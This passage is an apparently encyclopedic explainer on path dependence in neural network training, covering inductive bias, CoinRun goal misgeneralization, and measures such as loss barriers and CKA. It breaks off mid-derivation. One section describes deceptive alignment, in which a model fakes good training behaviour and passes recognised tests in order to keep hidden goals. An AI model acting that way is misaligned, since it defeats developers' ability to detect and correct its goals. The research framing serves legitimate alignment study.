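# High and low path-dependence views of neural network training

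## Two views of what decides the outcome of training

In machine learning, path dependence is the extent to which a trained neural network's behaviour depends on the details of its training process and the states it passed through. On the high path-dependence view, small or early differences in training can lead to models that generalise differently, meaning they respond differently to inputs unlike those in training. On the low path-dependence view, similar training processes reach essentially the same solution whatever happened early on. The dispute matters most in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because researchers often have to predict how a model will act in situations its training didn't cover.

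### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, its weights. Each weight fixes how strongly one simple unit in the network influences another. Training is a search for weights that make the whole function do some task well, and it needs a way of scoring failure. That score is the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the right answers. For a network g with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, a common choice is the sum of squared errors:

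L = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − g(xᵢ)‖²

The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. The training algorithm takes a few examples, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w is all the weights, ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss at that point, and η is the step size. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step up to billions of times. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards instead of right answers to copy, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned more reward more likely.

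The sequence of weight settings that a network passes through during training is its trajectory. Chance affects the trajectory through the initial weights and the order in which examples arrive. A single number, the seed, controls the generator that makes these random choices. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds therefore start with different weights and follow different trajectories. Both sides of the debate accept that the final weights will almost never match. They disagree about whether the finished networks behave alike, especially off-distribution, on inputs unlike the training data. Researchers are still studying this question. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) is an attempt to measure whether a finished network still depends on its initial weights.

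### Why the data leave the choice open

Universal approximation theorems show that neural networks are flexible enough to come close to any function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) draws the usual lesson that fitting the training data guarantees nothing about new inputs. For any set of examples, many functions agree on all of them and disagree elsewhere. Something besides the examples has to make training favour one of these functions over the others, and researchers call this inductive bias.

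Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), gave an illustration that alignment researchers have since reused. Suppose a network sees many pictures of "thneebs", all red and all of one shape. It must then choose which of two new objects is a thneeb: one with the same shape in a different colour, or a red one with a different shape. Most people would pick the first, but Cotra wrote that a network would probably pick the second. Both choices are consistent with the training pictures, so the network's choice would reflect an inductive bias different from ours rather than an error in the ordinary sense.

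In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) described a version with two classes, blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, whose colours swap after training. He said that the network always learns to classify by colour. Experiments support a weaker claim. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly. They trained two standard image networks on these pictures, then tested how well a linear read-out could recover each feature from the networks' internal activity. In one of the networks, AlexNet, it recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some of AlexNet's layers, shape was harder to recover than it had been before training. The preference also matched which feature was easiest to recover from the untrained network,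 so part of the outcome was set before training began. What a network represents internally is related to the rule it applies, but not identical to it. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that colour has a head start because a single pixel is enough to identify it, whereas identifying a shape takes many.

Other experiments support the opposite conclusion. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), the networks' preference among colour, shape and texture disappeared when the features gave equally strong signals, for instance by covering a similar number of pixels. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks of one common design that represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster.

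Photographs of real objects can reverse the result. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 networks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They then showed each network a test object with two others, one matching its shape and one matching its colour, and recorded which the network treated as more similar to it. On the main set of test images, the networks chose the shape match 63% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 5 percentage points. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was nearly identical, so it did not reveal this variation. The seed mostly affected the strength of the shape preference rather than its direction, since the average was about two and a half standard deviations above 50%. Testing any one network would therefore be enough to find out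 whether these networks lean towards shape, but not by how much.

The best-known case from reinforcement learning is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved it to random places. The agents still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. "Go right" had served as a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. To check whether the agents were heading for the wall, the researchers made it permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through.

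In a related maze game, the same team rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour again had more influence than shape, here on the agent's goal rather than on a label.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in CoinRun was consistent across several seeds, so training found the wrong rule reliably rather than by bad luck. The result is therefore not evidence of high path dependence, though it is easily mistaken for it. Both views allow a network to misgeneralise. They disagree about whether a second run with a slightly different starting point would misgeneralise in the same way.

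The rule changed when the training data changed. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at finding it. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find the coin anywhere after training with it scattered over only the last fifth of the level. Changing the training objective also helps. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents trained to limit their worst shortfall across levels instead of raising their average score. These agents pursued proxies less often, though they still sometimes did.

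Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued roughly that data matter more than inductive bias in a comment on Hubinger's talk. He wrote that image networks rely on texture because developers usually train them on small random crops of each picture, which don't contain whole shapes. Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to ask which of the two matters more, since fixing one and leaving the other free would allow almost any result. That seems right, and it also explains why people debating path dependence hold the data fixed and ask what else affects the outcome.

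### The two views

Hubinger put forward the two views in that same talk, which he gave to several groups of researchers and published in August 2022. He said that nobody understands the inductive biases of machine learning well, and he presented the views as two accounts of them that he found plausible.

In the high path-dependence view, different training runs can converge to very different models depending on the route each takes, so predicting the result requires studying those routes. Some internal structures can only form once others exist. Models many steps from the starting point are harder to reach, because every step has to go a particular way. Gradient descent also tends to follow the steepest way down, so a model that can only emerge through a long stretch of small gains may never emerge, however good it would have been.

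On the low path-dependence view, similar training processes converge to "essentially the same simple solution". A large network has so many weights, on this view, that training can in effect reach every solution with minimal loss, and it settles on the one that is simplest according to its inductive bias. To predict the result, one needs to know the data and what counts as simple, but not the order of events during training.

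Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, turned the contrast into the definition at the start of this section and described its extremes in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. At maximum path dependence, the circuits that form early differ from run to run, survive to the end of training and largely determine how the model turns out, so inspecting the network halfway through training reveals much about the final model. At minimum path dependence, runs turn out alike and the order of learning makes no difference. Late training often replaces clumsy early circuits with better ones, so a halfway inspection may reveal very little.

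Their diagrams illustrate the difference with two features, C and D, that cannot coexist in one network. An earlier feature, A, helps C to form, and another, B, helps D. If training ends once C or D has formed, whatever makes A appear before B also decides between C and D, so a small early change can alter the finished model. If training continues until a further feature, E, emerges and destroys both C and D, every run ends with E, and no trace of the early difference remains. The two cases look identical until E emerges, so watching only the first part of a run cannot distinguish them.

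The thneeb network fits both views. In Cotra's explanation, if gradient descent first finds a rule that recognises redness perfectly, little pressure remains to find the shape rule. This mechanism is path-dependent because learning one feature early removes the need for a later one. Hubinger's explanation is that colour is the simpler rule for gradient descent to implement, so the network learns it every time. As long as the simpler rule is also the first to form, the two explanations predict the same network. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the order of learning while keeping the final training data the same, for example by teaching a network shape first and then continuing on the ambiguous pictures.

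As evidence for high path-dependence, Hubinger cited the finding that copies of BERT, a language model, sometimes generalised alike and sometimes very differently after being fine-tuned (trained further) on identical data. He also noted that repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup can succeed or fail outright. As evidence for low path-dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network given an arithmetic task seems to learn nothing useful for a long time and then arrives at the exact algorithm. He also cited work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent produces a given solution about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that perform well.

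These four findings come from different tasks and kinds of training, so they could all be correct. Hubinger did not claim that they settled anything. He leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence but considered both possibilities plausible. He treated the two as separate worlds for the sake of argument, while saying that a continuum lies between them. In their joint post, Hebbar and Hubinger described themselves as mostly agnostic. They also presented path dependence as eight properties, each a matter of degree. They suspected, but had not shown, that these properties go together.

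### Why alignment researchers care

Hubinger noted that CoinRun can be fixed easily by moving the coin, so that the training levels, and therefore the loss, distinguish "go right" from "get the coin". His talk was about deceptive alignment, which has no such fix. A model is deceptively aligned, or "scheming" in Joe Carlsmith's term, when it behaves as wanted in training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* makes clear that the term applies only when the model chooses its outputs to keep training from changing it in ways it does not want, and not to deception in general.

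A deceptive model and a model that has the goal its developers intended both do well on every training example. If the developers add harder examples, a capable enough deceptive model does well on those too, since doing well is its strategy. The loss therefore favours neither model, and developers cannot tell them apart by watching their behaviour in training. Inductive bias alone then determines which one gradient descent produces, and the two views call for different ways of working out which it will be. On the high path-dependence view, one has to ask which goals a model is likely to learn first and what later training would do to them. On the low path-dependence view, one can ignore the training history and compare the finished models for simplicity. The degree of path dependence also affects how far one developer's experience applies to another's models. If it is low, laboratories that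 train in similar ways should get similarly aligned models, whether the alignment is good or bad.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied language models that misbehave across a broad range of questions after fine-tuning on one narrow task. They varied the learning schedule for one such task to look for a different solution that fitted the narrow data at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. For that task, changing the training path seems to have made little difference, although another schedule might have reached a better solution.

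## How path dependence is defined and measured

Path dependence covers several properties that could vary separately, so no single experiment can measure it. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger list eight such properties and treat each as an empirical question whose answer will vary by task and network design. They mostly describe what each property would look like rather than how to test for it, but suitable tests follow fairly directly from the descriptions.

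### Eight properties and their tests

The most basic property is variance across runs. To measure it, an experimenter trains the same network several times with different seeds, then compares how the finished models generalise and what they represent internally. The comparison has to include off-distribution inputs. One commenter on the post noted that a Stanford research centre had already released suitable models from five runs each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 600 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The commenter suggested giving each pair of models the same text and comparing the probabilities they assigned to each next word.

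Path dependence also includes sensitivity to small changes in setup other than the seed. For example, two laboratories might build broadly the same language model but differ in every detail of implementation. An experimenter can test whether these details matter by training each version with several seeds. If models from different versions differ no more than models from the same version trained with different seeds, the test has detected no effect from the details.

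When runs differ, they may lie along a continuum or fall into a few distinct clusters. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine asking a set of models five closely related reasoning questions. If clusters exist, each model might answer yes to all five or no to all five. Researchers could test this by training many models and counting how many times each answers yes. Clusters would appear as two peaks in the distribution of counts, with a gap between them. This takes more than a handful of runs, because three models that each scored zero or five could still have come from a continuum.

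Clusters are stable if a run that has joined one stays there. In that case, a nudge to the weights should either be almost completely undone by further training or be strong enough to move the network into the other cluster for good. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used a procedure that suits this test. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, added a controlled amount of noise to the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on the same examples in the same order, so any difference at the end came from the nudge. Varying the nudge's size and timing shows how large it must be to change the outcome at each stage of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had earlier given the two copies different data orders instead, which tests whether the ordinary randomness of training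 is enough to separate them.

One measure of path dependence is how well a model saved partway through training predicts the final model. For example, a reinforcement learning agent might end up with the wrong proxy in half of its training runs. Researchers could save a copy partway through each of many runs, guess from it which proxy the finished agent will have, and count the correct guesses. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so a score near 50% means the copy didn't help, and a score near 100% means the outcome was already settled when the copy was saved.

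To measure sensitivity to early interventions, the experimenter forks a run, deliberately changes the training of one copy, and then trains both copies identically to the end. The change might be a small amount of adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make the model fail), a few special examples, or some human feedback. Checking the result straight after the intervention isn't enough, because its effect may not last. Hebbar and Hubinger worry that adversarial training in the middle of a run might produce only "shallow patches" that later training erases.

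Two commenters on the post disagreed about whether the effects of deliberate changes to training should count as path dependence. One described a small network trained on toy data. Adding a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then removing it led to a different dividing line between the classes, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps. The other commenter agreed that such interventions can probably work, but wouldn't call that path dependence if almost all random starting weights lead to the same end state when nobody intervenes. The two commenters are describing different properties on the list of eight, since a training process like this one could have low variance across runs and still be highly sensitive to early interventions.

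Testing whether circuits survive training requires looking inside the network. The experimenter finds the circuit that performs some task midway through training, then switches off the same components in the finished network and checks whether the network can still do the task. If it can, later training has replaced the circuit, or at least built an alternative. Hebbar and Hubinger highlight the possibility that general-purpose circuitry develops late and wipes out large parts of the earlier circuitry because it handles more cases with fewer weights.

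The last property is whether the inductive bias has a closed form, meaning a formula that predicts which of two possible solutions training is more likely to find. A simple formula would count the components and connections in each solution and pick the smaller. A more complicated formula also qualifies if researchers can apply it without following the course of training. The alternative is a rule that predicts what the network will learn in the first 10% of training, then in the next 10% given the first, and so on. To test a formula, researchers would have to write it down in advance and apply it to new tasks. A negative answer is probably harder to establish for this question than for the other seven, since the failure of one formula doesn't rule out a better one.

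### Two kinds of consistency

Hebbar and Hubinger also reduce the subject to two questions: how well a model's mid-training properties predict its final ones (consistency over time), and how well one run's final properties predict those of a similar run (consistency between runs). Mid-training prediction and the survival of circuits belong to consistency over time, while variance across runs and sensitivity to setup belong to consistency between runs. Early interventions involve both, because the effect has to last and leave the altered run different from the unaltered one.

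The two kinds of consistency can combine in four ways. Suppose an experimenter trains ten agents on a game like CoinRun and records, halfway through training and at the end, whether each agent heads for the coin or simply runs right. The results below are hypothetical.

| | High consistency between runs | Low consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|
| **High consistency over time** | All ten run right at the halfway point, and all ten still do at the end. | Five run right at the halfway point and five head for the coin. Each agent keeps its rule to the end. |
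| **Low consistency over time** | Five run right at the halfway point and five head for the coin. By the end, all ten head for the coin. | Five run right at the halfway point and five head for the coin. The end result is again five and five, but an agent's earlier rule gives no clue to its later one. |

The top right cell is the pure high path-dependence view, and the bottom left cell is the low path-dependence view. Placing every training process on one scale from high to low path dependence assumes that the two kinds of consistency trade off, so that the remaining cells are rare. Hebbar and Hubinger say they don't know whether this is true.

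In the top-left cell, a developer could rely on both a halfway inspection and another developer's results, but in the bottom-right cell, neither would help. An experimenter who compares only finished agents can't tell the two left cells apart, and one who follows a single agent can't tell the two top cells apart.

Even if all ten agents learn to run right first and never stop, early training may still matter a great deal but happen to go the same way every time. As with the thneeb network, only changing the order of learning would reveal this.

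Hebbar and Hubinger nevertheless guess, without proof, that a "General factor of path dependence" underlies all eight properties, and that a single number for each training process would therefore account for much of the variation across tasks and network designs. Testing this would require measuring all eight properties on the same training processes and checking whether the scores correlate.

### Comparing weights

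All these tests require a way to decide whether two networks are alike. Networks can have similar weights, similar internal representations (the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside them), or similar outputs. Their outputs can also match on familiar inputs but differ on new ones.

A toy network shows why similar weights are a stricter requirement than similar outputs. It has two internal neurons and four weights:

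g(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁x) + a₂·max(0, w₂x)

Let w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1. For positive inputs, the output is 3x − 2x = x. Swapping the two neurons gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 3, and the network still computes the same function.

Weight distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of weights, θ and θ′:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √Σᵢ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

The toy networks' four weights differ by 1, 1, 4 and 4, so the distance between them is √34, or about 5.8. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different weights.

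The loss barrier takes account of what lies between the two networks. An experimenter blends their weights in varying proportions, measures the loss of each blend, and compares it with the same blend of the two original losses. The barrier is the largest excess:

B = max over α of [L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′)], with α between 0 and 1

Suppose the toy networks have one training example, with input 1 and correct output 1. Both networks output 1, so both have zero loss. Halfway between them, the weights are w₁ = w₂ = 1.5 and a₁ = a₂ = 1. This blend outputs 3, for a squared error of 4. No other blend has a higher loss, so the barrier is 4.

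This definition follows Kwok and colleagues. Frankle and colleagues instead subtracted the plain average of the two networks' error rates. If one network has an error rate of 8%, the other has 10%, and the rate climbs evenly between them, their method gives a barrier of one percentage point, while the interpolated version gives zero. This difference rarely matters, since Frankle and colleagues treated anything below 2% as no barrier. They tested 30 evenly spaced blends for each pair.

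Two networks count as in the same basin if there is no barrier between them. The test uses a straight line because, as Kwok and colleagues note, earlier work suggests that curved low-loss paths connect most or all solutions, so we would learn little about a particular pair by finding one.

The barrier of 4 in the toy example comes entirely from the order of the neurons and disappears when the neurons are reordered to match. Researchers therefore often run an algorithm to match the neurons of two networks before measuring the barrier. The algorithm may miss the best match, so a barrier may remain either because the networks compute different functions or because the matching failed.

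Weight distance is not a reliable substitute for the barrier. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier rose together in small image networks but had little or no relation in fine-tuned language models. A zero barrier doesn't guarantee identical networks either. Some pairs with no barrier between them still had different internal representations, probably because they handled individual examples differently.

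### Comparing internal representations

Comparing activity neuron by neuron would run into the same ordering problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids it with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. CKA measures how similar the activity is for each pair of inputs within each network, then compares those similarities between networks. The score is lower if a cat and a dog produce similar activity in one network but very different activity in the other.

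To calculate it, the experimenter shows both networks the same inputs and records the activity of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. After shifting each column so that it averages zero, the standard (linear) version is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means the representations are equivalent.

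For example, suppose two networks are shown four photographs: a cat by day, a cat at night, a truck by day and a truck at night. The first network has one neuron, with activity 1 for cats and −1 for trucks. The second has the same neuron plus one with activity 1 for day and −1 for night. If X and Y are the activity matrices of the first and second networks, then ‖YᵀX‖² = 16, ‖XᵀX‖ = 4 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √32, so CKA is about 0.71. If the first network also had the day-and-night neuron, CKA would be 1, regardless of the order of the neurons.

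CKA also stays the same if all the activity in a layer grows by the same factor or the whole pattern rotates. Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that stay the same under every reversible linear change. They proved that such measures generally can't distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, which is common in image networks.

The number of inputs also matters for CKA. With only two inputs, the formula gives exactly 1 for any two networks, provided that each responds differently to the two inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version in which a value near zero means no more agreement than expected by chance. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), a popular corrected estimator can give arbitrarily low scores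 when researchers sample a limited number of inputs and neurons, even if the underlying representations match perfectly. A CKA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs and neurons the researchers sampled and which version of CKA they used.

### Comparing outputs

The easiest way to compare outputs is to compare accuracy, but this reduces each network to one number. Prediction disagreement keeps more of the information. It is the share of N inputs on which two classifiers choose different labels, ŷ and ŷ′:

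D = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ ≠ ŷ′ᵢ]

The term in the sum is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. Suppose that two classifiers sort 1,000 pictures into cats and dogs, and each gets 900 right. Their disagreement depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
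| What chance would give | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 18% |
| None | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20% |

Both classifiers are 90% accurate in every row, yet in the last row they disagree on 200 pictures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, disagreement can't be smaller than the difference between the two error rates or larger than their sum. Two classifiers with 99% accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 2% of the test pictures. This low figure follows from their accuracy, so it isn't in itself evidence of low path dependence.

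Off-distribution inputs have no such limit. If one network recognises Cotra's thneebs by colour and another by shape, they will agree on every training picture and disagree on every picture where colour and shape point to different answers. Klabunde and colleagues note that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences between networks. Experimenters can measure disagreement even where nobody knows the right answer.

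With more than two runs, average pairwise disagreement can understate the share of inputs on which the runs don't all agree. If ten networks each make mistakes on a separate 1% of the inputs, any two of them disagree on only 2% of the inputs, but at least one network differs from the rest on 10%.

If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs may still have quite different representations, so a low CKA score between two runs doesn't show that they will behave differently.

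### Spread across starting conditions

Distance, barrier, CKA and disagreement all compare networks in pairs. To measure how much some feature of the starting point matters, researchers can instead vary it over a range and record what happens to the results. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* does this for initialization memory, the dependence of the finished model on the scale of its random starting weights. For each scale σ, the researchers train with several seeds s and average some metric m, such as test accuracy. The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest averages:

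Spread = max over σ of meanₛ m(σ, s) − min over σ of meanₛ m(σ, s)

In one setup, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a difference of 26.5 points before rounding. The networks still fitted more than 99.5% of the training data at every scale.

Averaging over seeds isolates the effect of scale, but it also removes differences between seeds. If two seeds scored 60% and 90% at each of two scales, the spread would be zero even though the seed made a difference of 30 points. The metric determines what kind of difference the spread measures. A spread calculated from accuracy measures differences in outputs, and it can miss differences that leave accuracy unchanged. Applying the same formula to the share of pictures that a network classifies by shape would reveal more about how the network generalises.

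### What the measures leave out

None of these quantities measures a goal directly. An agent that heads for the coin and one that runs right would show zero disagreement as long as the coin stayed at the far right. Moving the coin would tell them apart, but the experimenter would need to have already thought of "go right" as a possible goal. The new behaviour would also have several possible explanations, which is why Langosco and colleagues added their test with the permeable wall.

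Deceptive alignment makes this harder, since a deceptive model would try to give the desired outputs on any test it recognised as a test. Measures of weights and representations don't depend on the model's choice of outputs in the same way, but interpreting them would require knowing how a network encodes a goal. Without that knowledge, a high barrier or a low CKA score shows only that two networks differ internally, not whether they pursue different goals. Even two networks that these measures rate as very similar might have different goals.

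## Theory: when the end point does not depend on the path

A short proof shows that the order of the training examples does not affect the result of training a linear model, meaning one whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. The proof extends to very wide neural networks under certain conditions, and it also shows which parts of a model's history do affect the result.

### The linear case

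Suppose a model with weights θ computes a list of features φ(x) from an input x and outputs f(x) = φ(x)·θ. Let Φ be a table with one row of features for each training example, and let y list the right answers. If the model has more weights than examples, many settings of θ will usually fit the data exactly, so that Φθ = y.

With half the squared error as the loss, a gradient step on example i changes the weights as follows:

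θ → θ + η(yᵢ − φᵢ·θ)φᵢ

The expression in brackets is a single number, the model's current error on that example. Every step therefore adds some multiple of the example's own features to the weights. After any number of steps in any order, the total change is a combination of the rows of Φ:

θ − θ₀ = Φᵀc

Here θ₀ is the starting point and c is a list with one number per example. If training converges to an exact fit, then Φθ∞ = y, and substituting gives ΦΦᵀc = y − Φθ₀. As long as no example's features are a combination of the others', this equation has exactly one solution, so

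θ∞ = θ₀ + Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(y − Φθ₀)

The right-hand side contains neither the order of the examples nor the step size. The result is also the exact fit closest to θ₀. Anyone who knows the data and the starting weights can calculate it without simulating the training run, so this inductive bias has a closed form in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense.

A small case shows how the effect of training order can disappear. Suppose a model has three weights, all starting at zero, and two training examples with features (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), both with the answer 1. Let η be ½, so that each step removes the whole error on the current example. If the first example comes first, the weights after one step are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the second comes first, they are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Given the new input (1,0,0), the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. But if training goes on alternating between the examples, both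 models converge to (⅓, ⅔, ⅓), so an inspection after the first step would find a real difference that is absent from the finished models.

The proof requires each example to keep coming back until the model fits it. It also requires that an exact fit exists. If the data contradict each other, steps of a fixed size never settle down, and the most recent examples always have some extra influence. Finally, the proof requires each update to be a multiple of the example's features, as in plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its updates don't meet this condition and the proof doesn't guarantee that order is irrelevant. For a single example with features (1, 2) and answer 1, gradient descent starting from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4), while Adam moves both weights equally and ends near (⅓, ⅓), which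 also fits the example.

### Starting weights and discarded phases

The formula for θ∞ still contains θ₀. For example, suppose the model f(x) = w·x has two weights and is trained on one example, x = (1,1) with answer 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this example. If training starts at (0,0), every step raises both weights by the same amount, so training ends at (0.5, 0.5).

Suppose the developer first trains the model on a different example, x = (1,0) with answer 1. This takes the weights to (1,0). The developer then replaces that example with (1,1). The model already outputs 1, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the weights stay at (1,0) however long training continues. The two models agree on the final training data, but on the input (0,1) the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.

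If the first input stands for redness and the second for shape, the weight on shape stays at zero. This is a simple version of Cotra's explanation of the thneeb network.

In general, the final data constrain a linear model's weights only in the directions that the data's features span. Training leaves any part of θ₀ at right angles to those directions unchanged. Shuffling a fixed set of examples therefore has no lasting effect, but the starting weights do. So does any earlier phase whose examples never return, because it amounts to choosing a new θ₀.

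Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes this. It is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss for some small λ. In the example, the sum of the two weights and the difference between them evolve separately. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the data determine the sum, which gets about a fifth closer to its final value at each step. Only weight decay acts on the difference, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ = 0.999 at each step. Starting from (1,0), the difference is still about 0.90 after 100 steps, but it is below 0.01 after 5,000. From any starting point, the weights eventually reach about (0.498, 0.498). Whether the discarded phase affects the finished model therefore depends on how long training continues afterwards. Experiments on image networks have found that weight decay can also remove the influence of the starting scale.

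### Very wide networks

A neural network isn't linear in its weights, because the later layers work on features that the earlier layers are still learning. Close to its starting point, though, any smooth network is approximately linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) takes the place of φ(x). It lists how much the output on x would change with a small change in each weight. If the weights stay close enough to θ₀ throughout training for the approximation to hold, the linear result also applies here.

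Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave conditions under which this happens. The kernel of the title compares two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ)

After a small step on x′, the output on x changes by ηK(x, x′) times the error on x′. The kernel therefore measures how far learning about one input changes the network's answer on another. In an ordinary network, it depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks it approaches a fixed limit as the layers become infinitely wide. The limit depends only on the depth, the scale of the starting weights and the function that each neuron applies to its input, and it stays constant during training. With X for the training inputs and f₀ for the untrained network, the linear formula becomes

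f∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

Every seed gives the same K in this limit, but f₀ varies between seeds. An infinitely wide untrained network is in effect a random function drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and training changes it only as much as needed to fit the data. Two seeds will therefore agree on the training examples but may differ elsewhere. Researchers can remove this difference by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign. The untrained network then outputs zero on every input, and all seeds lead to the same function.

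The formula also describes an end point that training may take a very long time to reach. For squared error, Jacot and colleagues split the network's error into components that shrink exponentially at different rates. If developers stop training before the slowest components have faded, the network has not yet reached that end point.

Individual weights can stay almost unchanged because so many of them act together. In a layer of n neurons, a training step changes each neuron's activity by an amount of order 1/√n, which is around 0.01 when n is 10,000. These small changes all move the output in the same direction, so their sum is large enough to correct it.

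Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that width is only one way to get this behaviour. They called training lazy when a model and its linear approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. For squared error, this happens whenever the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f₀‖ / ‖Df₀‖²

The first factor is the initial error, Df₀ is the slope of the outputs with respect to the weights, and D²f₀ is how fast that slope changes. Multiplying the model's output by a large number α multiplies D²f₀ by α but the squared slope by α². If the untrained model outputs zero, κ therefore falls in proportion to 1/α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the data, and over such a short distance the model is nearly linear in its weights. Many networks also become lazy when their starting weights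 are larger, provided the initial output stays bounded.

### How lazy real networks are

To test whether this theory describes useful networks, Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network once normally and once with α set to ten million. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet. Older linear methods, which use fixed features instead of learning them, reach 82% to 84%.

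Part of this gap comes from incomplete training rather than laziness itself. The lazy networks fitted only 61% and 55% of their training data, far from the exact fit that the theory assumes, because some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. A linearised network designed by other researchers to avoid this problem reached 77.4%, which is much better but still well below the ordinary networks.

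A lazy network cannot learn features. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes an infinitely wide network of this kind as a linear model based on random features, regardless of its depth. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved that pretraining gives no advantage over random starting weights in the lazy limit. This holds when developers pretrain a network on one task, replace its final layer and fine-tune it on another, even if fine-tuning adjusts the whole network. Pretraining does help real language models, so the lazy limit leaves out something essential about them.

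Real networks may not be very far from the boundary, however. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) found in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* that standard starting scales put deep networks right at the edge of the lazy regime. Kwok and colleagues found that wider networks are more stable to weight perturbations, though not completely stable near the start of training. They also cite earlier evidence that a linear approximation describes training fairly well after an initial chaotic phase. If so, the linear formula might apply to the later part of a run, starting from a θ₀ that the chaotic phase determines.

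### When the weights move further

The simplest network outside the lazy regime multiplies two weights together, f(x) = uvx. Give it one training example, x = 1 with answer 1, and half the squared error as the loss. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

du/dt = (1 − uv)v and dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

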